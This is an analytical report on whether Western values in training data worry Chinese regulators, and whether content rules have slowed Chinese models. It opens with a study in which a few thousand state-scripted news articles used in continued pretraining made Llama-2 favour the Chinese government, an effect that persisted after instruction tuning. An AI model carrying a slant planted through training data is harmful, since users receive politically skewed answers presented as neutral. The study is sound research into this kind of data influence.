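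One study began with CulturaX, a public training dataset that draws on Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, closely overlapped in wording with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is around 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

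To test how such text affects a model, the researchers continued the pre-training of Llama-2-13b, a Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on news articles scripted by the government, another on other state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and gave it 144 prompts about China in Chinese. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which answers were more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

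In one example, the researchers asked the original Llama in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, and it answered yes. That answer presumably came from English text, since the model's training data contained little else, and this is the kind of influence Chinese critics fear. But a version further trained on 64,000 ordinary Chinese web pages also answered yes, while a version further trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. One question is weak evidence, but the result suggests that Chinese text in bulk may not produce the answers Beijing wants, and that the kind of Chinese text matters more than the amount.

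The best-known result comes from a separate test of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers asked it the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. On questions about China, the assistants found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the country 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. On the companion website for *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, the team repeats some of the tests on newer models, which still answer more favourably in Chinese.

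This result partly undercuts the worry, because American chatbots already tend to describe China more favorably when asked in Chinese than in English. Still, the Chinese answers may not be favorable enough for Beijing. When Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model gave the more pro-China answer to 99 percent of the prompts. The comparison can't show how much of this gap comes from training text and how much from the developers' later choices.

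None of the six studies in the paper varies the amount of English text in a model's training. The China experiments cover leaders, institutions and the political system, but not family, religion or individual freedom. They make it very plausible that English text carries a slant into Chinese models, but they don't measure how large it is.

### Can fine-tuning remove it?

A sceptical developer could accept that training data contains value bias and still argue that it hardly matters, because fine-tuning comes last and can override whatever the model learned earlier. TC260 seems to share some of this confidence, since it recommends "safety fine-tuning" to improve a model's answers and requires companies to fix problems they discover after launch.

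The Llama experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning isn't enough to remove differences created in pre-training, since they persisted after every version went through the same English instruction training. But that training was meant to teach the model to chat, not to change its politics, so the experiment provides little evidence about a company that deliberately trains its model to give approved answers. The design may also exaggerate the effect of the Chinese text, because models tend to be influenced more by the text they were trained on last. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that companies could use extensive fine-tuning to remove the difference between a model's Chinese and English answers.

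DeepSeek tried to address value bias before fine-tuning by filtering contentious content out of the pre-training data for its V2 model. The company reported that V2 did worse than some competitors on the moral questions in MMLU, a widely used American test for language models. DeepSeek attributed this to the filtering, arguing that the questions mainly reflect American values. It also had three people answer 420 of the questions, and they often disagreed with the official answers and with one another.

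If DeepSeek is right, this is the most direct sign that a Chinese company treated regional values as an engineering problem and changed its model's behaviour by changing the data. But the company didn't compare V2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered text, so the lower score could have another cause. If educated people can't agree on the answers, a low score may also reflect the exam more than the model's values.

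A later test gives some hint that a slant may remain in a model after it has been removed from the model's answers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes out before its final answer. They found that 6 percent of these reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories" and called this a new type of content risk. Those categories could include violence or pornography as well as politics, so this is weak evidence about values. A proper test would be to train copies of one model on different mixtures of English and Chinese text, fine-tune them all towards core socialist values, and check whether their answers still differed.

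## Do they expect the worry to hold back Chinese AI?

In spring 2023, several Western analysts expected China's rules to hold back its chatbots. They were writing about censorship and data requirements in general, and hardly any mentioned Western values. Chinese models have since come within a few months of the best American ones, so the forecast looks wrong, although Beijing also softened the rules the analysts had based it on.

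### What analysts expected in 2023

Helen Toner wrote in DigiChina's forum on the April draft that its demand for accurate and diverse training data would probably make Chinese groups "struggle to assemble the enormous datasets" they needed to keep up with foreign competitors. She pointed out that the amount of available data already limited how large and sophisticated a model could be. But she allowed that the rules might instead push Chinese teams to build better filters than anyone else had.

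Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, was more concerned about a clause requiring a chatbot's answers to be true. A language model learns patterns in text and has no separate mechanism for checking whether a statement is true, so Chen thought companies might delay commercial products or spend more on moderation than their Western rivals. The draft also left "truth" undefined, and Chen wondered whether an incomplete answer would count as false. Caroline Meinhardt, another contributor, noted that companies would need people's consent to train on their personal information. This requirement, which is unrelated to political values, would make it much harder to collect web pages in bulk.

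Irene Zhang (2023) was more dramatic in *China's New AI Regulations*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. Zhang wrote that China's AI ambitions were "fast approaching a head-on collision" with its censorship, which could leave the country "a pace behind the West". Zhang also doubted that regulators could enforce the draft regulations, since fact-checking all of a model's training data would take enormous effort.

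In June 2023, Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made a broader case in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in the magazine Foreign Affairs. They were answering American politicians and executives who feared that regulating AI at home would let China win. They argued that China trailed by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years.

Censorship was only one of their reasons. They also thought Chinese developers depended too much on research published abroad, and that a weak economy was driving startups overseas. Chips were another problem, because 17 of the Chinese models they had studied used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made ones.

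They argued that training a chatbot to avoid censored subjects would also make it less helpful on permitted ones, because developers had only crude ways of controlling a language model. Chinese companies had to be especially cautious because a mistake could have severe consequences for them. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The three authors concluded that Beijing's approach "could prove a real impediment".

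In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from the same month, Ding expected regulators to relax the data requirements, as they had with an earlier law on storing data in China. But he thought companies would remain responsible for political content. They would have to screen answers after the model had written them, which OpenAI didn't need to do, and might turn to business software instead.

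### How content rules could slow a company down

Yaqiu Wang explains for the Jamestown Foundation that a Chinese company training a chatbot on web pages has to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data. The company can also lose a lot of harmless text, because it must reject an entire website if it fails TC260's 5 percent test.

This happens whether the text is Chinese or foreign. A strict limit on English text would have burdened companies far more, since so much of the web is in English, but TC260 never set one. So the rule most closely tied to imported values was probably not the one that burdened companies most.

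In the DigiChina forum, Seaton Huang expected companies to need extra staff or specialised software to test their models and steer them away from forbidden answers, and to do more work for the security assessment. The cybersecurity company QiAnXin was already exploring compliance services. Paul Triolo warned that heavy guardrails could make a chatbot's answers too predictable to be interesting, in which case the company would lose users as well as money.

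Finally, the company has to decide when to launch. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* explains that the company must first complete the security assessment and register its algorithms. The penalties in the April draft gave it another reason to wait. Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $14,600) would hardly trouble a company like Baidu, but Irene Zhang noted that regulators could also shut down the service or start a criminal investigation.

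Of these burdens, only the lost data and the clumsy steering make the model itself worse. Extra staff make it more expensive, and legal caution delays its release. A heavily regulated company could still build an excellent model and release it a few months after its competitors.

### Beijing softened the rules

The April draft lasted three months. In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan describe how Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles suggesting changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. Singer and Sheehan call the draft's standard for training data "effectively impossible" to meet, and say the final Interim Measures reflected many of the experts' suggestions. TC260's detailed requirements were still burdensome, but they made it clearer how companies could comply.

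Ding had predicted this. Toner's forecast was about a draft that never took effect in its original form, so the later success of Chinese models doesn't fully test it.

Singer and Sheehan see the softening as part of a cycle of tighter and looser control. From 2017 to early 2020, China thought it was catching up, so it invested heavily and regulated little. By 2021, with the economy growing quickly and Chinese companies leading the world in facial recognition, the government cracked down on the technology industry. Then ChatGPT appeared while growth was slowing, and Beijing loosened control again. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second signatory of the Interim Measures, after the CAC, which Singer and Sheehan treat as a sign of the planners' growing influence.

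If Singer and Sheehan are right, forecasts that treat the rules as fixed will tend to exaggerate the damage. But their theory rests on only a few periods, whose boundaries they chose with hindsight. It also implies that success could bring stricter control. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, provincial officials reportedly began screening the company's investors, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports. But the economy was still weak, and venture capital for Chinese AI startups in early 2025 was down by almost half from a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan don't predict which of these pressures will have more influence.

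Filings with the CAC rose sharply in 2024, so approval doesn't seem to have become the barrier some people feared. But the rise doesn't show how long each company waited or how much it changed its model to get approved.

CSET wrote in December 2025 that it was "unclear to what extent" companies rushing to develop new models would heed China's standards on training data. China had finalised two standards that April, one on data labelling and one on pre-training and fine-tuning data, but CSET still hadn't found a public copy of either. If companies largely ignore the standards, their success is weak evidence that compliance wouldn't hold them back. Companies have more reason to worry about their chatbots' answers, which a regulator can check simply by asking questions.

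### How far behind are Chinese models now?

DeepSeek-R1 was the first strong evidence against the forecast. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), which studied the model's refusals to answer politically sensitive questions about China, notes that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Heavy censorship and high performance were evidently compatible. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recalls that Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, had thought censorship would make Chinese models unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT". Xu's prediction was about censorship itself, so the softening of the draft doesn't excuse it as it partly excuses Toner's.

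Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. He looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of AI capabilities. The strongest Chinese model on December 3, 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

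The gap was smaller when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, because a model falls further behind every day until its successor arrives. Measured at release, the main open-weight models compare as follows:

| Model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
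| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. American companies may also have stronger unreleased models. Even a ten-month gap, though, is far smaller than the gap of two or three years in 2023.

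Tests like these may miss some of the harm censorship does to a model, since they rely heavily on coding and reasoning, which rarely touch on censored topics. A model that refuses every question about Xi Jinping can still write very good code. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), the commentator She Zongming reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on a difficult coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4.

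Toner, Xiao and Ding may therefore have been right that censorship makes a chatbot less useful for discussing politics or the economy, but they seem to have overestimated its effect on everything else. *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, has proved more accurate. It argued that pessimists underestimated models built for industry and the ingenuity of Chinese companies.

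### Scarce data is a separate problem

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argues that a shortage of good Chinese data slows Chinese AI, which is a different claim from saying that censorship does. China has huge amounts of data, but government departments and companies keep it in separate silos, and Lu told Pierson and Wang that "resolving domestic hurdles for data flows is China's top priority". This kind of shortage can arise without censorship, for example when a hospital won't share its records with an AI company.

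The National Data Administration published a plan in 2026 that mostly addresses this kind of shortage. By the end of 2028, the agency wants high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, including scientific research, manufacturing and self-driving vehicles. It also wants government, business and universities to share data, and experts to replace cheap manual labellers. American data companies already hire mathematicians to annotate proofs and lawyers to mark up briefs. Little of the plan concerns Western values, because data such as a factory's machine records contains no views on human rights.

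WanJuan, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's collection, is a better example of how the two concerns overlap. It covers history, law, medicine, literature and other subjects, and developers anywhere can download it to build or fine-tune a model. Its existence suggests that a state laboratory can gather a lot of text the Party finds acceptable, but not that the text produces better models.

Censorship causes some of the shortage, as the Alibaba researchers said, because China routinely deletes online content. But the deletions began long before the Interim Measures, and relaxing the rules on chatbots wouldn't restore the deleted pages.

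Chinese companies have also got around the shortage in ways the 2023 forecast about datasets didn't consider. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many first built their models on Meta's Llama. They also rely heavily on distillation, as Lu noted. Both methods let a company benefit from a huge foreign dataset without collecting it, but they are also two of the most likely ways to import foreign values. Strict rules on Chinese web text could therefore make the original worry worse by pushing companies towards American models.

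Observers disagree about how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. American companies strengthened their defences against it in 2026, and some observers concluded from the two quiet months after Kimi K3's release that Chinese progress depended on copying. Moonshot said that K3's gains came from its own design. She Zongming sees K3.1 Pro, which appeared in October despite the new defences, as proof that Chinese models don't depend entirely on distillation. The release is some evidence for that, but Moonshot could have collected American models' answers earlier or found a way past the defences. It also has an interest in denying that it copied.

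### Have the forecasters changed their minds?

Some analysts have changed their views, at least about how far behind China is. Meinhardt and Graham Webster, who edited the 2023 forum, co-wrote the full *Beyond DeepSeek* report, which Stanford's AI institute produced with DigiChina. Its December 2025 summary states that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" of their global counterparts. ChinaTalk, which had warned in 2023 of a collision, wrote in *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* that it began that year "astonished by DeepSeek's frontier model".

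Toner has shifted her emphasis to hardware. In January 2025 she told Fortune that ending American export controls on Nvidia's chips would be a "huge victory" for China and DeepSeek. In an interview later that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she argued for controlling the machines that make advanced chips, since China can't easily buy them elsewhere. Chips were already part of the 2023 essay, so this is not a retraction. Ding still sees regulation as an obstacle, but *China's AI Implementation Gap* is about how widely Chinese businesses adopt AI, and in it he also blames a shortage of skills.

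A shortage of chips explains the remaining gap more convincingly than value rules do. In Foreign Affairs, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Singer and Sheehan suggested in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips might be delaying DeepSeek's next model. She Zongming observes that between late July and October 2026 Chinese companies released only "Flash" models, which favour speed and low cost over maximum ability. A shortage of computing power could explain this, but so could trouble with distillation.

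But a shortage of chips can't fully explain the lag. Two other CSET researchers, Jack Corrigan and Sam Bresnick, argued that R1 challenged the assumption that chip restrictions would seriously slow China down. Amazon's Ergo doesn't fit either explanation well. Amazon has plenty of chips and no duty to uphold core socialist values, yet in December 2026 its model was almost three months further behind the leader than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That may only mean that Moonshot is better than Amazon at building models. The strongest American laboratories also keep their best models closed.

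To measure how much the value rules hurt a model's performance, a company would have to train the same model with and without them. Even DeepSeek didn't do this when it filtered the data for V2.
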